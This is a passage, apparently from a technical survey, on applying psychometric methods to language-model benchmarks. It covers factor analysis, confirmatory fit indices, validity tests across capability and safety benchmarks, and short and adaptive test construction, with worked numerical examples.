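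Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Kearns then applied a transformation that stretches the scores near the guessing level and near 100%, and used a statistical model in which size influences the abilities. The dominant factor broke up into three, with 41%, 36% and 14%. The thesis also reports shares of 41%, 37% and 14% for the transformation alone, so the transformation broke up the factor and adding size made almost no difference. This still weakens the case for a dominant factor, which seems to depend on the scale of the scores.

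Size and general ability may also not be competing explanations. If adding parameters makes a model better at nearly everything, then size is a cause of general ability, and controlling for size removes part of what the factor measures. Correlations cannot show whether size has this effect or merely accompanies other advantages, such as more training data.

Release date is another possible explanation, because newer models are better at most things. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first principal component of five benchmarks explained 90% of the variance among 19 models. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, the first component still explained 77%, so progress over time doesn't fully explain the correlation between benchmarks either.

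Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. The first component across four benchmarks explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those from late 2024 onwards. The second figure is based on only four models, and with so few, four unrelated benchmarks would give around 60% by chance. The decline may be real, but these data cannot establish it.

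After the first component was removed, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden. However, the component is close to a plain average of the five benchmarks, so what remains is roughly each model's deviation from its own average. Five deviations that add up to zero have correlations of about −0.25 on average, whatever the benchmarks measure. Particular pairs may still be informative, such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, which stayed positively correlated at 0.59.

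In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small skills, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests share 25 skills on average, so their scores correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5, and a factor analysis finds one strong factor. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so a model trained on more or better text may acquire more of the small skills that many benchmarks need. Factor analysis cannot distinguish this from a general ability.

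### Whether the factors survive other tests and models

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% |
| Kearns, untransformed scores | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 component | 90% |

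These studies disagree less than they appear to in the table. Burnell and colleagues used a rotation that lets factors correlate, and their three factors correlated at 0.22 to 0.51. Their tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Another analyst could have described the same data as one general factor with three narrower ones beneath it, just as the first and third rows of the rotation table are two descriptions of the same four tests. Krakauer's 90% is high partly because it comes from PCA and partly because the 19 models range from Llama 2 to the first reasoning models.

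The positive correlation among text-based tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning holds across different benchmarks and pools of models. A builder who adds another such test should expect it to rank models much as the existing ones do, and has to show that it provides information they don't.

The pattern is weaker on other kinds of test. The eight safety benchmarks do not share one factor. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave up to ten models an image version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of completing visual patterns. Scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with the average on standard benchmarks. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the "general" factor covers only the kinds of test that researchers included in the analysis.

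The number of models can also overstate how much independent data there is. Kearns's 4,395 entries include many modified copies of a few base models, and unlike Ilić and Gignac, Kearns did not thin them out. Parallel analysis treats every entry as independent, so if a thousand entries are variations on one model, a quirk of that model can look like an ability.

### Where experts have to decide

Researchers must name the factors themselves, because the software does not. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the first author, a cognitive scientist, labelled each task with the ability it seemed to require, and the team used these labels to interpret the factors. Several tasks did not load as their labels suggested. TruthfulQA, labelled as domain knowledge, loaded on the reasoning factor, while two tasks labelled as deductive reasoning loaded on it only weakly. The team suggested that the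 factor might specifically represent inductive reasoning. That may be right, but the loadings cannot disprove a name that is revised to fit them, and a second expert might have chosen a different name.

It is better to have several experts sort the items before anyone sees the loadings, then measure how well the experts agree with each other and with the factors. Experts should also read the items that do not fit, and compare features unrelated to the construct, such as answer words, formats and marking methods. In bAbI, for example, listing the answers next to the groups would have immediately shown the pattern, which knowledge of deduction could not have explained.

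Experts must also decide whether a factor belongs in the benchmark, because the loadings don't show this. For example, a reading factor in a set of mathematics word problems is a fault if the score should reflect calculation, but it is part of the construct if the score should show how well a model handles homework as pupils receive it.

A factor's name is most useful when it leads to a prediction that could be wrong. If AdvBench and Health-ORSC share a factor of contextual harm, they should still load on the same factor after a language model re-scores the answers to both. If AdvBench instead loads with HarmBench, the original factor was a product of scoring by text search.

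## Confirmatory factor analysis: testing a claim about structure

Confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) tests a claim about which items or tests belong together. Researchers decide beforehand which loadings are zero, work out the correlations that would follow, and compare these with the correlations in the data.

A benchmark's design usually implies a claim about structure. A builder who publishes separate scores for mathematics and reading assumes that the mathematics items measure one ability, that the reading items measure another, and that mathematics items correlate with reading items only because the two abilities are related.

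### From a design to predicted correlations

Suppose a benchmark has six tests, two each in mathematics, reading and coding. According to the design, each test loads only on the factor for its own subject, and the three factors may correlate. The loadings form a table Λ with six rows and three columns, in which the researcher fixes 12 of the 18 entries at zero. A second table, Φ, contains the correlations between the factors, and a third, E, contains the variance peculiar to each test. Together they imply a covariance matrix for the tests:

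Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + E

The implied correlation between two tests in different subjects is the product of their loadings and the correlation between their factors. If every loading is 0.8 and the mathematics and reading factors correlate at 0.72, each mathematics test should correlate with each reading test at 0.8 × 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.46. Two mathematics tests should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The off-diagonal entries of E are all zero, so tests correlate only through the factors, which is again the assumption of local independence.

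A program then searches for the loadings and factor correlations that bring Σ as close as possible to the observed matrix. In this example, it adjusts nine numbers (six loadings and three factor correlations) to reproduce 15 observed correlations. The difference, six, is the number of degrees of freedom, which measures how many ways the claim could fail.

For right-or-wrong items, the observed matrix usually consists of tetrachoric correlations. A benchmark with thousands of items has far more loadings to estimate than there are models to provide data. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) therefore analyses each model's average score on each benchmark, a practice called parcelling. Parcelling makes the calculation feasible, but the averages hide faulty items and dependence between items within a benchmark.

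### Four structures for the same six tests

Suppose the observed correlations are 0.64 within each subject, 0.46 between mathematics and reading, 0.29 between mathematics and coding, and 0.26 between reading and coding. The table shows how four common structures account for them.

| Structure | Claim | Result on the six tests |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | One ability explains every correlation | Poor fit: the best single factor implies a correlation of 0.24 between the two coding tests |
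| Correlated factors | Each subject has its own ability, and these abilities are related | Exact fit, with factor correlations of 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40 |
| Second-order | A general ability affects the three subject abilities, which affect the tests | Exact fit, with general loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for reading and 0.5 for coding |
| Bifactor | Each test depends directly on a general ability and on an unrelated ability specific to its subject | Exact fit, with general loadings of 0.72, 0.64 and 0.40 and specific loadings of 0.35, 0.48 and 0.69 |

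In the bifactor structure, the coding tests correlate at 0.40² + 0.69² = 0.64, and a mathematics test correlates with a reading test at 0.72 × 0.64 = 0.46. The last three structures imply the same correlations, so, as with rotated factors, more data from these six tests could not distinguish between them. CFA can therefore reject the single-factor structure but cannot determine whether a general ability exists.

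The structures can differ more in larger designs. With six subjects there are 15 correlations between factors, and a second-order structure has to reproduce them all with six general loadings. The bifactor structure is more flexible because it lets each test have its own ratio of general to specific loading, whereas a second-order structure requires the same ratio for every test in a subject.

### Fit indices and their thresholds

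The basic measure of misfit is χ² (chi-squared), which grows with the gap between the implied and observed matrices and with the number of models tested. If the structure is exactly right, χ² is about equal to the degrees of freedom, df. With thousands of models, even trivial gaps produce a large χ², so researchers mostly rely on indices derived from it. Two common ones are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the comparative fit index (CFI):

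RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

N is the number of models tested, and χ²₀ and df₀ come from a baseline in which no variables are correlated. RMSEA is the misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. CFI is the share of the baseline's misfit that the structure removes, so 1 is best. A third index, the standardised root mean square residual (SRMR), is the typical size of the difference between an observed correlation and the one the structure implies.

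By convention, a model fits well if its RMSEA is at most 0.06, its CFI at least 0.95 and its SRMR at most 0.08. Federiakin also accepts an RMSEA of up to 0.08 and a CFI above 0.90. These thresholds come largely from simulations of ordinary human studies. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that such studies had 200 to 500 people and fewer than 30 variables, and that the indices also depend on the size and character of the data.

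Fit indices can support different conclusions about the same result. When Ilić and Gignac fitted a bifactor structure to 12 tests and 591 models, χ² was 250.42 with 44 degrees of freedom. RMSEA was therefore √[206.42 / (44 × 590)] = 0.089, which is poor, but CFI was an excellent 0.984. The tests correlated so strongly that the baseline model fit very badly, and removing 98% of its misfit still left a good deal. Ilić and Gignac had first tested a second-order structure, but it gave two of the narrower factors negative residual variances, which are impossible. They then built the bifactor structure after an exploratory analysis of the same data and let three pairs of residuals correlate.

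Researchers often find such additions with modification indices. For each parameter fixed at zero, the modification index estimates how far χ² would fall if that parameter were estimated freely. If the parameter is zero, the index exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. The expected parameter change estimates the size and direction of the error. A positive value for a pair of items means that they have more in common than the factors imply. They may be near-duplicates or share a nuisance factor that the structure leaves out.

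Researchers can make almost any structure fit if they freely add the correlations that modification indices suggest. Fifty items have 1,225 pairs, so about 61 indices would pass the 5% cutoff of 3.84 by chance even if the structure were exactly right. An added correlation is credible if the items' content explains it and it reappears in new data.

### Six structures for the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues carried out the largest confirmatory study of benchmark items so far. They analysed the answers of 4,287 models to 20,743 items from six benchmarks. The models had been submitted by March 2025 to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) test knowledge and reasoning. IFEval tests whether models obey explicit instructions about their answers, and MuSR tests reasoning over several steps without strict logical form. The sixth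 benchmark is the hardest level of MATH.

The researchers compared the four structures above with two more. One has a separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark, which people tacitly assume when they treat every benchmark as a test of something different. The other is a bifactor structure whose specific factors may correlate with each other.

The researchers could not feasibly fit a structure to all the items at once, so they drew a small random set of items from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to the sample, repeated this 400 times, and combined the results. Because a more flexible structure nearly always fits better, they added two controls. First, they predicted answers held back from the fitting and measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing). Second,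 they shuffled the labels, so that each "benchmark" was a random mixture of items, and fitted the structures again.

| Structure | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI | CFI with shuffled labels | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.090 | 0.215 | 0.344 | 0.113 | 0.900 |
| One general factor | 0.059 | 0.131 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.868 |
| Second-order | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.885 |
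| Correlated factors | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.804 | 0.779 | 0.677 |
| Bifactor | 0.049 | 0.113 | 0.843 | 0.797 | 0.905 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.043 | 0.096 | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.718 |

The data clearly rule out independent factors. The gaps between the other five structures are much smaller, and the second-order and correlated-factor structures are practically tied. Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor structure as the best compromise between fit, prediction and simplicity, and treat the correlated bifactor as an upper limit on what a more flexible structure can achieve.

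Five of the six structures meet the usual threshold for RMSEA, but none meets the threshold for CFI or SRMR. Hardy and colleagues reply that thresholds made for a few hundred people are unsuitable for thousands of models, because tiny discrepancies then count as misfit. This is a fair defence against χ², but a weak one against SRMR, which measures the size of the discrepancies directly. A typical gap of 0.11 between observed and implied correlations is not tiny. The bifactor structure fits better than most of the others but still leaves a lot unexplained.

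### How far the controls answer the objections

Psychometricians distrust bifactor structures because they fit almost anything. Each item gets two loadings instead of one, and the specific factors can absorb whatever the general factor misses. Here, the bifactor structure improves on the single factor's CFI by 0.083 with the real labels and by 0.037 with shuffled ones, so a little under half of its advantage comes from flexibility alone. The rest is evidence that items from the same benchmark share something beyond the general factor. For the correlated bifactor structure, nearly nine-tenths of the advantage remains after shuffling.

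The held-out predictions are less helpful for choosing between structures. The bifactor structure scored 0.905 and the independent factors 0.900, with standard errors of about 0.01, so the structure that fits the correlations worst predicts answers about as well as the preferred one. Apparently, a model's other answers on the same benchmark are enough to predict the held-out ones. The two structures with correlated factors predicted much worse, which Hardy and colleagues interpret as overfitting. A numerical problem in the fitting or scoring seems at least as likely, because the correlated-factor structure adds only 15 correlations to the independent one and had about 3,000 models per repetition to estimate them from.

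Drawing new items 400 times shows that the results do not depend on a lucky selection of questions. They could still depend on the selection of models, because every repetition used the same pool, which contains many near-copies of a few base models. The study corrects for these near-copies later, when it estimates the effects of model size and contributor, but not when it compares structures.

No control of this kind can show what causes the correlations. A general factor would also appear if the benchmarks merely shared many small skills, as in Godfrey Thomson's example. Hardy and colleagues also say that choosing a structure does not establish that its factors exist. They add that nobody has yet studied whether bifactor structures exaggerate the general factor for language models as they do for people.

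### Leftover dependence and changes in rank

Modification indices averaged over the repetitions showed that every structure left some relationships between pairs of items unexplained. Most structures underestimated how closely items from different benchmarks were related. The clearest overestimate was for items from MuSR and IFEval, possibly because training a model to follow instructions raises its IFEval score and slightly lowers its MuSR score.

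Like any failure of local independence, this makes total scores look more precise than they are. It also suggests that benchmark names only partly indicate what items have in common.

Scores on the specific factors were often unreliable. In the bifactor structure, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85 in the test data. The specific factors for IFEval and MATH reached 0.68 and 0.62, but those for the other four benchmarks were between 0.25 and 0.29. These values come from small samples of items, and full benchmarks would give more reliable scores. Still, reporting what GPQA measures beyond general ability requires many more items than reporting the total score.

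Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general factor, and this ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard. Of the about 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1%, only one was also in the top 1% by the general factor, though about 90% were in the top 10%. The rankings agreed more at the bottom, where 64% of the leaderboard's lowest 1% were also in the lowest 1% by the general factor.

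The researchers conclude that top positions are highly sensitive to noise, but some of the change in rankings has other causes. The leaderboard gives IFEval the same weight as the other benchmarks, so a model tuned to follow instructions does better there than in a ranking by the general factor, although following instructions may be exactly what a user wants. The statistical model behind the new ranking also uses each model's size, training type and contributor, which can pull an estimate towards what is typical for similar models. The result is a good reason to distrust small differences at the top of a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that the new ranking is right.

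### Convergent and discriminant validity

A factor structure describes the relations among the tests in the analysis. To find out whether a benchmark measures the construct in its name, a researcher also needs to choose which tests to compare it with. Convergent validity means that a test correlates strongly with other tests of the same construct. Kearns gives the example of MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and MathBench, which should rank models similarly if they all measure mathematical reasoning. Discriminant validity means that a test correlates less strongly with tests of different constructs.

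Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the two ideas in 1959 in the multitrait-multimethod matrix, for which researchers measure several constructs by several methods and correlate all the results. Suppose a benchmark builder tests both reasoning and refusal of harmful requests with multiple-choice questions and with open-ended questions graded by a language model. The invented correlations below show two possible outcomes.

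| Pair of tests | If scores follow the construct | If scores follow the format |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct, different format | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Different construct, same format | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Different construct, different format | 0.20 | 0.15 |

In the second outcome, the two multiple-choice tests agree regardless of what they are meant to measure. Discovering this requires at least one test in another format.

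### The study of fifty-six benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to 56 existing benchmarks. Seventeen cover four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 cover seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal. The researchers ran 53 models from 31 families on all the benchmarks, using at most 1,000 items from each. They then grouped the benchmarks by what their developers said they measured. For instance, they put a benchmark of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" under safety detection.

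The analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four no longer separated the best models from average ones, and the other four seemed to rank models by how well they followed an answer format. One of these, bAbI, instructs models to reply with a single word, but the answer key for 52 of its 1,000 items is a two-step route, such as "west north". Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong.

The researchers correlated the model rankings on every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. For the 37 with right-or-wrong items, they also fitted a Rasch model to each pair twice, first with a single ability for both benchmarks and then with a separate ability for each. A higher AUC for the second version means that separate abilities predict held-out answers better, while a difference near zero means that one shared ability is enough.

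Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. Within refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. The item-level results showed a similar pattern, with separate abilities raising the AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same label and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. Both gains are small, and their narrow confidence intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of items but not from the choice of models.

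Except for summarisation, the capability labels mostly failed the discriminant test. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with each other. The gain from separate abilities was 0.016 between two reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 between a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other.

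Refusal and over-refusal (the rejection of harmless requests) showed the clearest separation, with a gain of 0.062, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. A single tendency towards strictness, like the factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, would explain this pattern as well as two separate abilities would, because the shared Rasch model cannot represent a trait that raises one score and lowers the other. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason, but do not report doing so for refusal or over-refusal.

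The study also checked whether the method of measurement affected scores. A model's race and gender bias scores from the same benchmark were more alike than its gender bias scores from different benchmarks. This is good evidence that a bias benchmark's results depend more on its design than on which group it covers.

The evidence about scoring formats is weaker. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, shared format predicted a high correlation better than shared concept did, especially when the researchers compared scoring by a language model with all other formats. But the benchmarks scored by a language model were all refusal benchmarks, and only one refusal benchmark, SGBench-mcq, used another format. The researchers also count the strong correlation between reasoning and comprehension benchmarks as an effect of format, although general ability could explain it. Only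 SGBench-mcq offers a case that fits their explanation, because it grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues tested individual benchmarks with a relabelling test, which takes the average size of a benchmark's correlations with a rival group and subtracts the average for its own group. BBQ's accuracy score was closer to reasoning than to bias by 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. This agrees with the results of Ai2 and of Burnell and colleagues. It matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new models. DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, was closer to knowledge by 0.14, but this result is less secure because the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the correlation in the same data. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, was much closer to its own group than to any of three capability groups.

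A word such as "bias" may cover several separate things, and developers often define their concepts too loosely for anyone to tell a failed measurement from a different definition. Desai and colleagues therefore do not conclude that safety benchmarks are badly made. They also acknowledge that they did not control for the general ability that affects scores on most benchmarks. This matters for the relabelling test because any benchmark on which stronger models score higher will correlate with reasoning. They suggest subtracting the first principal component from each benchmark and repeating the analysis.

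### Structural and predictive tests can disagree

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, controlled for another shared influence on scores, release date, to test whether "economic" benchmarks measure something distinct. These benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. GDPval, for example, covers work from a range of occupations. Zhu used scores on 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, for 96 configurations of recent models (the same model at two reasoning settings counts twice), and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

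After the adjustment for date, parallel analysis supported only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Zhu also predicted each economic benchmark from the other 11. The average of the 11 explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was statistically clear with the linear methods, which predicted best, but with decision-tree methods the three factors did worse than the average.

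The two results are compatible because a second dimension may be too weak to pass parallel analysis with 96 configurations and still improve predictions slightly. However, the three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks slightly more, on average, so the improvement is not evidence that economic benchmarks are special. The predictors for each economic benchmark also included the other three, and Zhu notes that leaving out all four at once would be a sharper test. The economic benchmarks did load together when Zhu forced the analysis to extract three factors, and Zhu offers this pattern as a hypothesis for a confirmatory analysis of new data.

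## Shorter and adaptive tests

Once a builder has calibrated a benchmark by estimating the difficulty and discrimination of every item, new models may not need to answer all of them. Running one model on all of HELM takes more than 4,000 GPU hours or about $10,000 in fees, according to *Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which argues for testing AI systems the way examiners test people. Early attempts to shorten benchmarks include tinyBenchmarks, which estimates a model's MMLU score from 100 items, and metabench, which reduced six benchmarks to 3% or less of their items.

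People also shorten benchmarks to improve them. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, distinguishes compression from repair. Compression aims to reproduce the full benchmark's scores or ranking at lower cost. Repair removes faulty items and should change the scores, because the original result is not worth reproducing. A short test that closely matches the full benchmark saves money but keeps its faults. If their results differ, only evidence from outside the benchmark can show which is better.

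### A fixed short form

A fixed short form gives every model the same subset of items. The simplest way to build one is to add up each item's information over the abilities of the calibration models and keep the items with the highest totals. However, the resulting form can measure one range of ability very precisely and the rest poorly. Suppose a builder wants two items to measure models at θ = 0 and θ = 2. Items 1 and 2 both have a = 2 and b = 0, and item 3 has a = 1.5 and b = 2.

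| Short form | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 2 | Standard error at θ = 0 | Standard error at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 2.66 |
| Items 1 and 3 | 1.10 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.26 |

Items 1 and 2 have the highest totals (1.07 each, against 0.66 for item 3), but together they provide almost no information about the stronger model. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested an alternative method, which adds at each step the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. Here it would choose item 3, then item 1.

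The difference was large on Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues. With 51 items chosen by the alternative rule, the ranking of held-out models correlated at 0.87 with the full benchmark's ranking. The correlation fell to 0.68 when the 51 items were chosen by total information, lower than the 0.78 for items drawn at random.

An ability estimate from a short form can also be converted back into a percentage. The usual method combines the model's actual answers with its predicted chances on the items it did not see:

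estimated full score = (1/N) × [Σ yⱼ over items given + Σ Pⱼ(θ) over items not given]

where N is the number of items in the full benchmark.

### Three steps of an adaptive test

An adaptive test chooses items separately for each model, as exams such as the Graduate Record Examination do for people. The software starts with a provisional ability estimate, gives the model the item most informative at that ability, updates the estimate and repeats. It stops when the standard error is small enough or the model has answered a set number of items.

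Suppose an item bank contains five items, and the software starts with a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This prior counts as one unit of information, so the standard error is 1/√(1 + total item information), which is 1 at the start. The table shows each item's information at the current estimate.

| Item | a | b | At the start (θ = 0) | After step 1 (θ = 0.49) | After step 2 (θ = 0.95) |
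|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0 | 0.56 | Used | Used |
| B | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.53 | Used |
| C | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| D | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

1. The software gives item A, and the model passes. The most plausible ability, given the prior and this answer, is 0.49, with a standard error of 0.82.
2. Item B is now the most informative. The model passes again, so the estimate rises to 0.95 and the standard error falls to 0.72.
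3. Item C, which was a poor choice at the start, is now the best one. The model fails it, so the estimate drops to 0.76, with a standard error of 0.62.

After step 1, item E's difficulty almost exactly matches the model's estimated ability, but item B is still about six times as informative because it discriminates better.

A standard error of 0.3 would require total information of about 11. An item with a = 2 adds at most one unit, so the test would need at least nine more such items. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes an adaptive medical test, converts standard errors to reliability with the formula 1 − SE², so a standard error of 0.3 corresponds to a reliability of 0.91.

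The calculated standard error can understate the actual error. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) calibrated five benchmarks on more than 3,000 models and stopped each test once the standard error fell to 0.1, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. On HellaSwag, models needed an average of only 41 of the 5,600 items. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average size would be about 0.08. The actual average difference from the full-benchmark estimate was 0.157 on HellaSwag and 0.155 on WinoGrande, though only 0.064 on TruthfulQA. Some of the gap may arise because the researchers used a different estimator for the full benchmark.

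Another likely cause is that choosing the items with the highest estimated discrimination favours those whose discrimination is overestimated by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by calibrating items separately on two halves of their pool of models. The 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept 28% of it in the other. When the researchers added a prior that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values, the figure rose to 68%.

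### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) introduced Fluid Benchmarking, an adaptive method for six benchmarks: ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. They fitted the two-parameter formula separately to each benchmark, using public results from 102 models. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during each model's training.

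They measured validity by comparing a model's rank on one benchmark, such as ARC Challenge, with its rank by accuracy on another that targets the same capability, such as MMLU. They measured variance by how much scores jumped between neighbouring points in training, relative to the overall improvement. They measured saturation by correlating scores with training progress, since scores on a saturated benchmark stop rising. The table compares the adaptive method with random selection, scored either by accuracy or by estimated ability.

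| Measure | Items | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability | Adaptive items, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: rank distance (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variance: total variation (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Saturation: correlation with progress (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
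| | 100 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

With 100 items, scoring by ability produces most of the gain in validity, and adaptive selection produces most of the fall in variance. A builder with calibrated items can therefore get much of the gain in validity without an adaptive test. Adaptive selection matters more to a developer who tests a model repeatedly during training and needs to distinguish real progress from noise.

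Fluid Benchmarking also selects fewer items with wrong answer keys, because a wrong key tends to lower an item's estimated discrimination. Random sets of 100 MMLU items contained an average of 0.75 items known to be mislabelled, compared with 0.01 for adaptive sets.

The evidence that Fluid Benchmarking improves validity is incomplete because it covers only pairs of benchmarks that should agree. Li and colleagues report a similar result for MMLU's college and high-school chemistry sections, where rankings by ability correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.44 for rankings by accuracy. In both studies, the agreement may have risen because weighting items by discrimination brought every score closer to the general factor that most benchmarks share. Ruling out this explanation would require a test of discriminant validity.

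Ability scores can delay saturation but not prevent it. Over the last 30% of one model's training, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items stayed flat while the adaptive ability estimate kept rising. But items that no calibration model passed all receive the same maximum difficulty, so they cannot show how far a much stronger model has advanced.

In one trial, Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The tests needed about 20 HellaSwag items early in training and more than 80 midway through. Ling and colleagues point out that such rules save few items when two models are close, since separating them may take almost the full benchmark. Adaptive tests also take longer per item, because the choice of each item depends on the previous answer.

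### The advantage over random selection

Claims that a short test saves 97% or more of the cost need to be compared with what a random sample of items would save. If a model scores p on a benchmark of N items, the standard error of its score on k random items is

√[p(1 − p)/k × (N − k)/(N − 1)]

If a model scores 80% on 1,000 items, estimating that score from a random 50 of them gives a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. Rankings are more reliable than this error suggests when every model answers the same sample, because an unusually easy sample raises all their scores. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) similarly concludes that random sampling often works well but is unstable, so an individual sample can be misleading.

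Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared chosen items with random ones on held-out models. They built three fixed tests of 25 items each, one for each factor they had found in their eight safety benchmarks. The 75 items make up less than 2% of the full set.

| 25-item test | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
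| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing items by information made a clear difference to the ranking on truthfulness but almost none to the results on contextual harm. The benefit of adaptive selection also varied. With ten items, it estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than random selection. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score across all eight, about 55 random items matched 25 adaptive ones. Random selection therefore cut the full 5,067 items by 98.9%, and adaptive selection by 99.5%.

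The extra saving is worth having when each answer requires a human judge or a long run by an AI agent. For a cheap multiple-choice benchmark, a somewhat larger random sample is simpler and needs no calibration.

### Predicting performance on other tasks

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a few items predict a model's scores on tasks it has not attempted, whereas short forms are usually tested on how well they reproduce results from the full benchmark. Its dataset, WILD, contains the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In its statistical model, performance on every item depends on a general ability and up to three narrower ones. The software picks the item that is expected to improve its predictions for the target tasks most.

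After a model had answered 16 items, its predicted scores on 112 held-out tasks were off by an average of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 items, the average error was less than 6 points. These predictions are useful for a rough profile of a new model but too coarse to rank close competitors.

The 112 tasks were new to the model being tested, but the researchers had already fitted the statistical model to 55 other models' answers to them. The method therefore cannot predict scores on a benchmark that nobody has run. The researchers also assigned tasks at random and counted different subjects of the same examination as separate tasks, so the method sometimes predicted performance in one subject from answers in a closely related one. They left explicit reasoning models out of the main analysis.

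The study also shows that the number of items is a poor measure of how many tokens (the units of text that models process) a test uses. For GPT-4o, an average item from one set of puzzles about faulty tables used 60 times as many tokens as an MMLU question about world religions. Choosing items by expected benefit per token reduced the total needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 tokens to 22,000. Just choosing the items that used the fewest tokens did not work.

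### Content that selection can remove

The main objection to these methods is that a shorter test may measure something narrower than the original. An item has high discrimination if success on it rises with the ability that most of the other items share, so choosing items by discrimination favours those that resemble the majority.

Suppose a medical benchmark has 90 items on diagnosis with a = 1.5 and ten on dangerous drug interactions with a = 0.4. An item's maximum information is a²/4, which is 0.56 for a diagnosis item and 0.04 for a drug item. An adaptive test would rarely, if ever, select a drug item. A model that passes 80% of the diagnosis items and none of the drug items would score 72% on the full benchmark. On the short test, it could get the same score as a model that passes 80% of both.

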